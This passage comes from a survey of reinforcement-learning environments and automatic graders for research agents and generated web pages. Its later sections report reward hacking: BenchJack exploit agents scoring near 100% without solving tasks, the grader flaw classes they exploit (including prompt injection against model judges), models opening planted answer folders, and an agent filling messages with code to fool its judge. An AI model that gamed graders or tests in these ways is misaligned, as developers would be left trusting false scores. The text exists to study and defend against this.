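Suppose pasting has spread to four of the eight runs. Those four score like A, and the other four score like B. The mean score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.075. Each pasted report therefore has an advantage of +1 and each of the others has −1, so training makes pasting more common.

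The model that writes criteria now detects this habit and adds the criterion "copies long passages instead of explaining them", with a weight of −3. Report A's score falls to $(9.5 - 3)/10 = 0.65$, while B's stays at 0.80. The advantages switch signs, and the next update makes pasting less common.

The new criterion helps only if it is added while some runs still avoid pasting. If all eight runs pasted, each report would lose the same 0.3, the advantages wouldn't change, and the software would remove the criterion for failing to separate the reports. The software would also remove it once no runs pasted, and GPT-4.1 would have to write it again if pasting came back.

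### Rewarding citations

DR Tulu attaches each citation to a particular claim and links it to a snippet of text that the agent retrieved. During training, a model extracts the claims from a report and a judge gives each claim $c$ two scores. The first, $r(c)$, is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on whether the cited text supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. The second, $p(c)$, is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 otherwise. A claim without a citation gets $p(c) = 1$, and its $r(c)$ is 0 if it needed a citation and 1 if it didn't. The two scores combine into

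$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}$$

with $f(c) = 0$ if both are 0. The citation reward is $0.6\bar{f} + 0.4V$, where $\bar{f}$ is the average over all claims and $V$ is the share of cited snippets that really exist in the agent's search results.

Suppose a report makes four claims. One has full support, one has partial support, one needs a source but has none, and one needs no source. Their scores are 1, 0.67, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. If every cited snippet exists, the reward is 0.80. A report whose citations all lead to real snippets that support none of its claims would still get 0.4.

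The researchers turned this reward off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps, because it had levelled off and the extra model calls slowed training. In a test over the next 650 steps, the average benchmark score was 61.2 with the reward off and 60.6 with it on. But citation quality later declined, apparently because maintaining it requires some continuing reward, and they turned the reward back on for the last 650 steps.

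### What the training gained

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 trajectories, mostly from GPT-5. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions, which took 70 days on 16 GPUs. More GPUs wouldn't have helped, because search services limited the rate of requests.

The four benchmarks cover scientific literature (ScholarQA-CS2), health (HealthBench), questions from 75 research fields (ResearchQA) and general topics (DeepResearch Bench).

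| Agent | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| DR Tulu, fine-tuning only | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| DR Tulu | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |

The paper gives 53.9 as the average after fine-tuning, but the four scores average 54.5. DR Tulu costs about $0.002 per question on ScholarQA-CS2, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's agent.

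DR Tulu's lead of 15.6 points over Tongyi DeepResearch exaggerates the difference in content. Half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score depends on citations, and Tongyi's agent gets zero for that half because it doesn't produce any. Without the citation scores, DR Tulu's lead in the overall average shrinks to about six points.

Three 500-step runs compared different criteria, starting from an earlier fine-tuned model that averaged 54.7. The average rose to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with criteria written from memory, and 56.7 with fixed criteria based on search results. Nearly all of these gains came from ScholarQA-CS2, and scores on ResearchQA fell in all three runs. In a longer comparison, adding new criteria during training improved the average by at most two points over the search-based criteria alone. Reinforcement learning gained 11 points overall, so most of the improvement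 probably came from long training on criteria specific to each question. However, the gap between fixed and updated criteria was still widening, so new criteria may matter more in longer runs.

The method doesn't depend on a strong judge. After 1,000 steps, a model trained using Qwen3-8B to write the criteria and judge against them averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 for one trained using the GPT models.

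However, a higher training reward didn't always mean better reports. A model that wasn't fine-tuned first received more reward during reinforcement learning but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that it learned preferences specific to the training judge. Changing the criteria can't prevent this if the judge stays the same.

### Grading against a reference report

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, had experienced specialists write 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. For each task, a judge model writes criteria and weights under four headings: comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. It then scores the agent's report and a reference report on every criterion. If their weighted totals are $a$ and $b$, the agent's final score is

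$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

A report as good as the reference therefore scores 50%, and DR Tulu's 45.4% corresponds to about 83% of the reference's total. Du and colleagues introduced the reference because judges gave nearly every report a high score when they read it alone. The references came from Google's Gemini Deep Research, which, as expected, led the original results with 48.9%. Reports in a similar style may have an advantage, and judges may not notice what the reference omits.

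*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses criteria written by people. It has 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks, with weights from −5 to 5, and uses the same scoring formula as DR Tulu. The writers had strong technical backgrounds but weren't specialists in each topic. Gemini Deep Research scored highest, at 67.7%. The agents lost credit mostly for failing to connect their sources or for leaving out things that the user hadn't requested but an informed reader would expect. Longer reports tended to score somewhat higher, which could be because they contained more information or just had more chances to match a criterion.

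*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest benchmarks, adds direct comparisons between reports. Nine systems each wrote reports on 40 tasks, such as assessing Japan's market for elderly consumers. On that task, one report could estimate total demand under several scenarios while another describes groups of customers, and both could pass a checklist. The benchmark therefore uses 776 criteria to rate reports individually and 323 guidelines to compare them in pairs. The judge receives the passages behind each difference and can request a check of an important claim, first on the cited page and then through a search. It compares every pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges may favour whichever report comes first.

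### How often judges agree with people

In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du and colleagues had three experts score reports from four agents on each of 50 Chinese tasks. In comparisons of two reports, the judge picked the same one as the experts 71.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 68.4% of the time. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another expert, though neither was very reliable. The judge's average scores for the four agents correlated almost perfectly with the experts' averages, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the correlation has only four data points.

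Sharma and colleagues measured agreement on single criteria with macro F1, which averages a judge's accuracy over the possible verdicts, so a judge can't do well by passing everything. With two verdicts, met or not met, the judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76, at least 12 points below the best agreement between people. Adding a third verdict for partly met lowered their scores to between 0.53 and 0.57, although some drop is inevitable with more options. When a model expanded and reworded the human criteria, agreement with two verdicts fell to between 0.51 and 0.56. DR Tulu trains with three verdicts and model-written criteria. Its criteria come from search results and may be clearer than the reworded ones, but the researchers didn't compare its training judge with people.

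The judge in *CompareDR* matched human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs, or 86%. This doesn't show that judges have improved since Du and colleagues' study, because the reports were different and people could declare a tie. The judge's macro F1 was only 0.64 on 119 deliberate revisions of reports, for which people had confirmed whether the quality changed. It seems better at choosing between two different reports than at noticing a specific improvement or fault.

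Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived criteria from 3,079 Chinese financial reports and found substantial agreement between two automated judges. This shows that the criteria are clear enough to apply consistently, but the two judges could share the same mistakes, so it doesn't show that an analyst would reach the same verdicts.

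### Unsupported citations

*DeepResearch Bench* checks citations separately from quality. A model pairs each statement in a report with the page it cites, then reads the page and decides whether it supports the statement. Du and colleagues' results are from 2025:

| Agent | Citations supported | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8 |
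| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 41 |

Between 10% and 22% of citations therefore failed the check. At these rates, a typical Gemini report had about 25 unsupported citations, and a Perplexity report had three or four. Gemini's report contains more supported facts, but checking every source in it would take a reader much longer.

This check ignores claims without citations. ScholarQA-CS2 also measures recall, which falls when claims lack adequate support. DR Tulu scored 90.5% for citation precision and 71.6% for recall, compared with 77.4% and 43.1% for OpenAI's agent. Some of that gap may come from how citations are evaluated, since DR Tulu supplies the exact snippet while OpenAI's agent gives only a web address, so software has to download the page.

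Developers can also leave out citation checks. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), on an agent from the Chinese company Meituan, gives quality scores from *DeepResearch Bench* but no citation results.

### Well supported and still wrong

A citation check can show that a source makes a claim, not that the claim is true. If a bus manufacturer's brochure understates the loss of range in winter, a report that quotes it accurately passes the check. A report could also pass if it cites ten favourable studies and omits the best unfavourable one. A rubric catches that omission only if whoever wrote it knew about the missing study.

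Criteria can contain errors too. DR Tulu's initial criteria come from search results, so the agent could earn credit for repeating a mistake from a popular page. Shao and colleagues had a model with web search check the specific claims in their criteria, and it rated 97% of those in the initial criteria and all of those in the later ones as correct. But they told it not to mark down claims it couldn't verify. False statements on points the rubric doesn't reward usually don't lower a report's score unless a negative criterion covers them.

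A report's accuracy is best tested with questions whose answers experts have established independently. Shao and colleagues used 47 such questions about gene variants that cause disease. Systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the experts' facts than DR Tulu, although DR Tulu was competitive on how well its citations supported its claims. In one published answer, DR Tulu concluded that a variant linked to migraine makes a protein overactive. It cited sources throughout but reported finding no laboratory test of that variant, so even a perfect citation score couldn't show whether the conclusion was right.

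## WebUIProof: judging generated interfaces by using them

Unlike a report, a web page is meant to be used. If a model writes the code for a shopping page, the environment has to check whether the page looks right and whether its buttons, forms and totals work. WebUIProof grades the page itself, whereas CUA-Gym's agents built pages for other agents to practise on.

*WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) grades pages by having a computer-use agent use them. On ordinary web pages, the best of eight models earned 46% of the available credit. The agent agreed with people on 82% to 86% of a sample, so some of the lost credit may be due to errors by the agent.

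### What a screenshot misses

The older way to grade a generated page is to compare its screenshot with a reference image. *1D-Bench* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) still does this for tasks from Alibaba's shopping platforms, where a designer's image determines how the page should look. Its score relies mainly on LPIPS, which compares two images using features that a neural network extracts. The score also accounts for text and layout.

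This works for copying a design, but a screenshot captures only one moment, so it can't show whether a "Buy" button works or a menu opens. The method also needs a reference image, while a request for a stock report page has many good answers that look different from each other.

### How WebUIProof builds and runs its tests

WebUIProof has 219 tasks with about 3,000 tests. Of these tasks, 149 are ordinary pages, such as dashboards, social profiles and games, and 70 are interactive 3D simulations. Each task has a written specification that describes the page and lists the elements it must contain.

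For the ordinary pages, the model DeepSeek R1 first generated an example page from an existing prompt. An agent then explored the page, listed its elements and wrote tests for them. If no test mentioned an element, the agent wrote one for it. The tests now mention 97% of the required elements, but they can still be wrong. For example, the agent guessed what a tab on R1's page did, and the specification now requires every other model to include a tab that "likely switches the display to a summary view".

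An evaluation has four steps:

- *Generation.* The model receives the specification and writes one file. For ordinary pages, this is a component for React, a library for building interfaces. For 3D simulations, it is a complete HTML page.
- *Build.* Software puts the React component into a fresh project and compiles it. The 3D pages don't need this step.
- *Rendering.* A browser without a visible window opens the page.
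- *Testing.* For each test, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B sees the page with its controls numbered and takes up to 15 steps. It then reports full, partial or no completion.

Partial completion gets half credit, and a page that fails to build scores zero. A vision model also scores appearance, but only during training. In the benchmark, some of the tests cover appearance.

| Model | Ordinary pages that failed to build | Score, ordinary pages | Score, 3D pages |
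|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.4% | 46.1% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.2% | 42.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 480B | 33.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32.9% | 41.9% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 41.4% | 23.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.6% | 40.8% | 32.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 46.3% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3 405B | 47.3% | 36.2% | 19.5% |

The 3D results are more consistent with scoring 292 separate tests than with scoring 70 tasks, so the score seems to be an average over tests, like OSWorld 2.0's partial score.

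Build failures account for much of the lost credit. Claude Sonnet 4 earned about 66% on ordinary pages that built. Some pages failed because they imported an icon library that the project didn't include. The prompt requires models to install any extra packages, but also to return only code and leave the dependency files alone. A model can't do both, so these failures are partly due to the environment.

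These models are also old by the standards of late 2026. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on WebGen-Bench, the source of 101 of WebUIProof's prompts. GPT-5.5 scored 59.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.0%, and all their pages started. But the models returned plain HTML, so these results don't show that newer models would avoid WebUIProof's build failures.

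### A total that doesn't update

In an invented example, a shopping page offers a mug for $12. The basket shows a quantity of 1, a plus button and a total of $12. The code sets the total with `useState(price * quantity)`, and React uses that value only when the page first loads. When the user clicks the plus button, the quantity changes to 2 but the total stays at $12.

| Check | What it examines | Result |
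|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison | The page before any click | Passes, because the first screenshot is correct |
| Build | Whether the code compiles | Passes, because the code is valid |
| Model that reads the code | What the code should do | May notice that the total never changes |
| Agent with a test for the total | The total after a click | Fails the page, because it shows $12 instead of $24 |
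| Agent without a specific test | Whether a click changes anything | Passes, because the quantity changed |

An agent that uses the page therefore finds the fault only if it checks for the right thing. A test that requires the quantity to change would pass this page too.

### VisRL: three signals in one reward

Tsai and colleagues also use their environment to train models, with a method they call VisRL. Apart from small penalties, such as one for invalid pages, the reward is

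$$r = 0.6\,r_{\text{vision}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{agent}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{code}}$$

- $r_{\text{vision}}$ is a vision model's score for the screenshot. Half of the basic score is for design and half for the number and variety of visible controls.
- $r_{\text{agent}}$ is the share of the testing agent's actions that succeed.
- $r_{\text{code}}$ is a bonus for code with a richer structure, such as code that handles clicks.

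In training, unlike in the benchmark, the testing agent has no prewritten tests. It finds the page's controls, and a vision model suggests actions to try. An action succeeds if the expected text appears or the page visibly changes. The mug page would pass because the quantity changes.

Even if the agent noticed the wrong total, the penalty would be small. If one of three actions failed, the reward would fall by 0.1. A gain of less than one point on the five-point appearance scale would make up for it, and the model could earn that by adding buttons that do nothing.

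The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, to imitate pages that DeepSeek R1 wrote, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model wrote three pages and learned from the one with the highest reward.

| Training | Ordinary pages that failed to build | Score, ordinary pages | Score, 3D pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56.3% | 26.1% | 32.4% |
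| Appearance reward | 41.4% | 38.8% | 36.5% |
| VisRL | 36.1% | 41.8% | 37.4% |

VisRL raised the score on ordinary pages by 15.7 points, almost to the level of much larger models. About three quarters of this gain came from more pages building successfully. The average credit for pages that built rose only from about 60% to 65%.

The appearance reward alone produced most of the improvement. This makes sense because a page that doesn't build can't produce a good screenshot, so rewarding appearance also teaches the model to write code that compiles. The full reward added three points on ordinary pages and one on 3D pages, which is weak evidence that the testing agent helped.

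In a separate comparison, giving the testing agent more weight in the reward raised the share of pages that passed all the agent's interactions from about 28% to 37%. But this share was measured by the same kind of lenient agent used in the reward. Rewarding only the agent's results led to plain pages that worked, while rewarding only appearance led to attractive pages that often didn't work.

### When a test fails

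If a tester reports that the total stayed at $12, the page may be broken, or the tester may have clicked next to the plus button or read the total too early. In training, the tester's mistakes teach the model to avoid correct code.

Tsai and colleagues compared the tester's verdicts with people's on 100 samples from ordinary pages. The two sets of verdicts agreed on 86% for Claude Sonnet 4, 82% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85% for the model trained with VisRL. Most disagreements were between neighbouring verdicts, such as partial and full completion. Allowing 15 steps instead of five eliminated timeouts, and most remaining errors came from failing to find the right control. With errors this common, the one-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on ordinary pages is weak evidence that either model is better.

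The comparison with people didn't include 3D pages, where testing is probably harder. A 3D scene is a single drawing area, so the tester can't pick out the objects in it as numbered controls. One test requires dragging the mouse to rotate a galaxy, but one of the paper's two lists of the tester's actions leaves out dragging.

Wang and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of error. Their tester plays browser games for up to eight turns, and a model judge compares the screenshots before and after each action. The judge puts any failure into one of five categories:

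| Category | Meaning | Probably at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate miss | The tester missed its target | Tester |
| Timing issue | The action came too early or too late, or was too short or too long | Tester |
| Illegal or rejected | The action broke the game's rules, such as firing without ammunition | Tester |
| Action ineffective | A valid action hit its target but nothing useful happened | Page |
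| Uncertain | The evidence doesn't settle the question | Unknown |

To support this diagnosis, software records which element was under the pointer. It also pauses the browser's clock while the tester thinks, so a moving target stays in place. Pausing the clock would have solved the moving pop-up problem in OSWorld 2.0.

The mug page doesn't fit any of these categories well, because the click worked but the result was wrong. The judge would have to mention the total in its separate list of weaknesses. The categories also don't fully protect a good page from a bad tester, because a quarter of each action's score depends on whether the tester performed it correctly. When the tester caused most of the failures, the judge that scores the whole run should report lower confidence, but that doesn't affect the reward.

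The researchers rated more than 70 pages themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and compared their ratings with the overall scores. They didn't report a similar check of the categories. A correlation of 1 would mean that a grader's scores rise and fall exactly in line with people's.

| Grader | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading only the code | 0.07 |
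| Code, screenshots and a rubric | 0.31 |
| Agent using the page, with Qwen3.6-27B | 0.61 |
| Agent using the page, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 |
| Agent using the page, with Qwen3.8-27B | 0.84 |

Using the page clearly helps a model judge it, although a weak model is a much worse tester. The pages came from only ten prompts, so the difference between the two best testers is weak evidence that one is better.

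A more direct check would be to run the tests on pages that people have confirmed work, where any reported failure is the tester's error. Developers could then add a known bug, such as the frozen total, and see how often the tester finds it.

Another approach is to check the result of using the page. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) tests systems that generate a small interface for each request, such as changing a flight booking. A simulated user fills it in, an agent carries out the request, and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. This catches forms that look good but can't submit the right values, which a model judge may score highly. But the simulated user or the agent could also cause errors in the database. And on the mug page, the database could contain the correct order for two mugs even though the customer saw the wrong total.

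### Better function, worse appearance

Wang and colleagues used their tester to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 640 requests, mostly for browser games. With only the tester's reward, the functionality score on a separate set of games rose from 56.1 to 60.5, but the appearance score fell from 81.5 to 71.3. In a mild case of reward hacking, the model had learned to write simpler pages with a few easily verified interactions.

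To prevent this, the researchers brought back the screenshot comparison. GPT-5.5 wrote a reference page for each request, and a model judge deducted points if the trained model's page looked clearly worse. The page didn't have to resemble the reference. The appearance score recovered to 82.3, while the functionality score, at 58.2, stayed above its original level.

### Finding the code responsible

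Even an accurate score gives the model little information about what to change. A page's code can run to thousands of tokens, and GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a model judge to find the code responsible for each fault. This feedback determines how strongly each token affects training, but the generating model never reads it.

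If a page scores below its group's average, tokens in the faulty code count three times as much as usual, and tokens in related code count 1.5 times as much. If a page scores above average, tokens in faulty and related code count as usual, and all other tokens count 1.2 times as much. This avoids strongly reinforcing a mistake just because the page was better than the others.

The reward itself is 0 for invalid code, 0.1 for a page that fails when it runs, and between 0.2 and 1 for a page that works at least partly, depending on how well it meets a rubric. The researchers compared several versions on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of small web applications:

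| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.9% |
| Reward only if the page meets every requirement | 27.0% |
| Graded reward | 33.0% |
| Graded reward, always penalising faulty code | 37.0% |
| Graded reward, with token weights | 41.3% |

The all-or-nothing reward hardly helped, probably because in many groups every page failed at least one requirement, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. Adding token weights to the graded reward improved the result by eight points. Each figure is the average of eight evaluations, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

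The judge in this study infers from the code how a page would behave, without using the page. The gain is surprising because Wang and colleagues found that scores based on code alone had almost no correlation with human scores. One possible explanation is that Jin and colleagues give their judge specific requirements to check. Another is that GRPO only needs the judge to compare pages written for the same request.

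Wang and colleagues instead identify the code that works by recording which functions run during each successful action. They give that code up to about 1.5 times the usual weight in good pages and as little as half in poor ones. They don't penalise particular code for failures because the cause may be code the model never wrote. If the mug page's plus button had no code behind it, for example, there would be no faulty tokens to penalise. Adding these weights raised the overall score on games, which combines appearance and functionality, from 70.3 to 75.3.

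### Editing over several rounds

In WebUIProof, the model writes each page once, whereas 1D-Bench also lets it revise the page over a multi-step trajectory. In 1D-Bench, the model starts with the designer's image and a description that was exported from the design software and may contain errors. It then writes the project's files, and the harness builds and renders the page. If this succeeds, the model receives a screenshot, a map of the differences from the designer's image and a similarity score; if it fails, the model receives the error log.

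In the terms of a decision process, the files are the environment's state and writing to them is the action. If $C_k$ is the set of files at the start of round $k$ and $u_k$ is what the model writes, the next state is

$$C_{k+1} = T(C_k, u_k)$$

where $T$ applies the changes. The harness clears the conversation after each round but keeps the files, so the model continues from its code and the latest feedback. For training, the reward is the final similarity score, or 0 if the last version doesn't render.

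| Model | Rendered, one round | Rendered, several rounds | Final score, one round | Final score, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 93.2% | 49.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9% | 97.7% | 74.0 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 97.7% | 79.6 | 79.5 |

The final score is the average similarity multiplied by the share of pages that rendered. Most of GPT-5.2's improvement therefore came from repairing pages that had failed to render. 1D-Bench has 204 test tasks, but these percentages fit a set of only 44 (97.7% is 43 of 44), so Gemini's decline probably comes from a single page.

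Xu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on these trajectories, but the similarity score fluctuated without lasting improvement. They suspect that a single reward after three rounds gave the model too little guidance. The model also had to rewrite a whole file to change anything in it, which made it harder to tell which edits had helped.

More rounds would not fix the mug page, because its first screenshot already matches the design. Feedback from an agent that uses the page could reveal the frozen total. When Wang and colleagues gave this kind of feedback to the untrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its functionality score on games rose from 56.1 to 62.8 after two rounds of revision. Their trained model's score went from 63.2 to 62.7 after three rounds, although its pages looked better.

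## BenchJack: auditing automatic graders for false passes

A grader that accepts the shopping page with the frozen total gives a *false pass*, which is credit for work the agent hasn't done properly. Agents can also get false passes without attempting the task. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, a system that searches benchmarks for ways to do this. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a single task. The result doesn't show that anyone obtained a published score this way.

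### Four cases that look alike

Reward hacking, or earning credit without doing the intended work, is easy to confuse with other outcomes. Suppose an agent has to delete Amazon's cookies from Chrome, as in OSWorld. Four different things can happen:

- *An honest wrong answer.* The agent clears the browsing history by mistake and reports that the cookies are gone. This becomes a false pass only if the grader misses the error.
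- *A legitimate unforeseen solution.* The agent deletes the entries with a database command instead of using Chrome's settings. The cookies are gone, so it deserves the credit.
- *Contamination.* The model saw a recording of this very task in training. It does the work, but its success is weak evidence that it could do a new task.
- *Reward hacking.* The agent leaves the cookies in place and alters the data that the grader will read.

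The categories can overlap. An agent that finds a leaked answer by accident has met contamination, but one that searches for the answer key, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp, may also be hacking. Intent is hard to establish because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, therefore counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose. It includes attempts that failed or that the agent later reversed, but puts false claims of success in a separate category.

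An agent can also reach the right result by breaking the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found this in 27% to 78% of the successes that agents reported, according to *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026).

### What the Berkeley audits found

The team's first audit, in April 2026, covered eight benchmarks. Its exploit agent completed no tasks but scored 73% on OSWorld, about 98% on GAIA and about 100% on the other six, as Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*.

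*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed with a larger audit of ten benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena but not GAIA. The exploit passed more than 90% of OSWorld's tasks, compared with 73% in April. AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, was the only benchmark where the exploit's pass rate stayed below 90%.

BenchJack guides a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark computes its scores and where the grader relies on anything the tested model can influence. It then searches for eight classes of flaw. Finally, it writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks, and runs it through the benchmark's official scoring. The program may use only the information and actions available to a model during a real test.

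| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Main flaw in |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers within reach | The agent can get at the correct answers | WebArena, MLE-Bench |
| Code execution | The grader runs code that the agent controls | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Prompt injection | The agent's output can contain instructions to a model judge | none |
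| Weak text matching | The right keywords are enough to pass | WebArena |
| Gaps in the logic | The checks don't cover what the task requires | MLE-Bench |
| Misplaced trust | The grader relies on output that the agent can alter | OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | none |

BenchJack reported 219 flaws, but the number of flaws is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is. Most flaws affect either a single task or every task in the benchmark, and one that affects every task can matter more than dozens of single-task flaws.

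### Possible hacks and published scores

An audit like this doesn't show that any developer's published score came from hacking. BenchJack read the benchmark's code and tried to cheat, whereas an ordinary agent usually can't see the grader and is told to do the task. Scores on OSWorld also rose gradually over two years, but if an agent had exploited a flaw affecting nearly every task, its score would have jumped almost to 100%. Occasional hacks are still possible, and finding them requires examining the runs. For *OWE-Bench*, language models read every run, and people checked each finding against the agent's commands.

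Some models have hacked coding tests. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model that took about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench from the project's history. They also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which saw o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hack in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Neither case involves desktop or web tasks.

### Planting shortcuts to see who takes them

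To measure how often agents hack, researchers can plant a shortcut and have software detect when an agent uses it, so nobody has to interpret the agent's behaviour. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with text games such as Wordle. They gave agents a simulated file system that contained, for example, a hidden file with the solution or an exploitable bug in the game code.

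Across 12 models, agents used a planted shortcut in an average of 17.2% of three-game runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In further experiments with some of the models, hacking generally became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it for every model but didn't eliminate it. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again.

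*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. Each has an extra folder named "admin" that contains the reference solution and the tests. The researchers ran five agents on every task without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs. A general request to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and a warning about leaked information reduced it to 5.7%. When instructed not to open solutions or tests, the agent never opened the files.

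Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved differently: it hacked in 47.7% of runs without a warning and 59.8% with the general one, though the gap could be chance with one run per task. Even when told not to read the folder, it hacked in 16.3% of runs. The general warning is the most realistic condition, because developers can't warn an agent about a flaw they haven't found.

Some flagged runs were less serious than the word "hack" suggests. The folder has a note describing its contents, but the published text includes no instruction to stay out. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, admitted it in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. However, the software detects only the planted shortcuts, so agents may also have hacked in other ways.

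The rates also depend heavily on the kind of shortcut. Four of the five models took two other coding benchmarks that measure reward hacking. They hacked in 78% to 100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but in at most 2% on EvilGenie. A model's rate on one kind of shortcut is therefore a poor guide to its general honesty.

### Why false passes matter more in training

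Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 10 succeed and another 2 pass falsely. In a test, it scores 12% instead of 10%, a small error. In training, however, one in six of the rewarded runs reinforces the wrong behavior. GRPO would give real successes and false passes in this group the same advantage, about +2.7. Supervised fine-tuning on the passing runs would have the same problem, because a sixth of the examples would be wrong.

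An honest mistake that passes the grader does the same harm as a deliberate hack. If false passes are easier to produce than real successes, their share can grow.

Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), simulates a phone with apps such as email, contacts and a calendar. The grader compares each action that changes something in the apps with a reference solution. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent answers, and uses a language model to judge flexible content such as the text of a message.

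When the researchers used this grader for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to mislead the judge on search tasks, where the only graded action a successful run needs is the message giving the user the answer. The agent filled these messages with increasingly complex code. In one case, it had to name the contact with whom the user had the most appointments, and the judge accepted a message that contained no meaningful answer.

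The researchers added a check on the message's style that works the same way for every task. In follow-up experiments, this check stopped the hack and prevented new ones, though the researchers give no figures.

Among 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of those that Gaia2's grader passed were correct, compared with 53% of those passed by a model judge alone. This is strong evidence for combining exact checks with a judge. But the labelled runs came from various models attempting the benchmark. The grader could still fail during training, when an agent can spend thousands of attempts learning what the grader accepts.

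### Rising reward, falling correctness

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), Moya, Thornley and Lin work out when a model gets worse from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the rewards come from automatic checks. They assume a fixed grader that accepts every correct response but also accepts some wrong ones.

Let $p$ be the share of responses that pass and $q$ the share of those passes that are false. The share of correct responses is then $p(1-q)$. In the example above, $p = 0.12$ and $q = 1/6$, so 10% of responses are correct. If training raises $p$ to 0.50 and $q$ to 0.90, the average reward has more than quadrupled, but only 5% of responses are correct. In general, correctness falls whenever

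$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where the dots denote rates of change. The left side is the loss from false passes replacing correct ones, and the right side is the gain from more responses passing.

Whether $q$ grows depends on how the model's parameters affect three groups of responses: correct ones ($G$), false passes ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, let $\bar{s}$ be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction of parameter change that makes the group more likely fastest. The share of false passes grows exactly when

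$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the gradients stay the same. The more common false passes are, the more they influence the next update, so they can reinforce themselves. The first term can counteract this, because it is negative when learning to do the task properly also moves the model away from the shortcut.

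The starting share of false passes can therefore determine whether correctness keeps improving. In a simple simulation, reward and correctness both improved when the share was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

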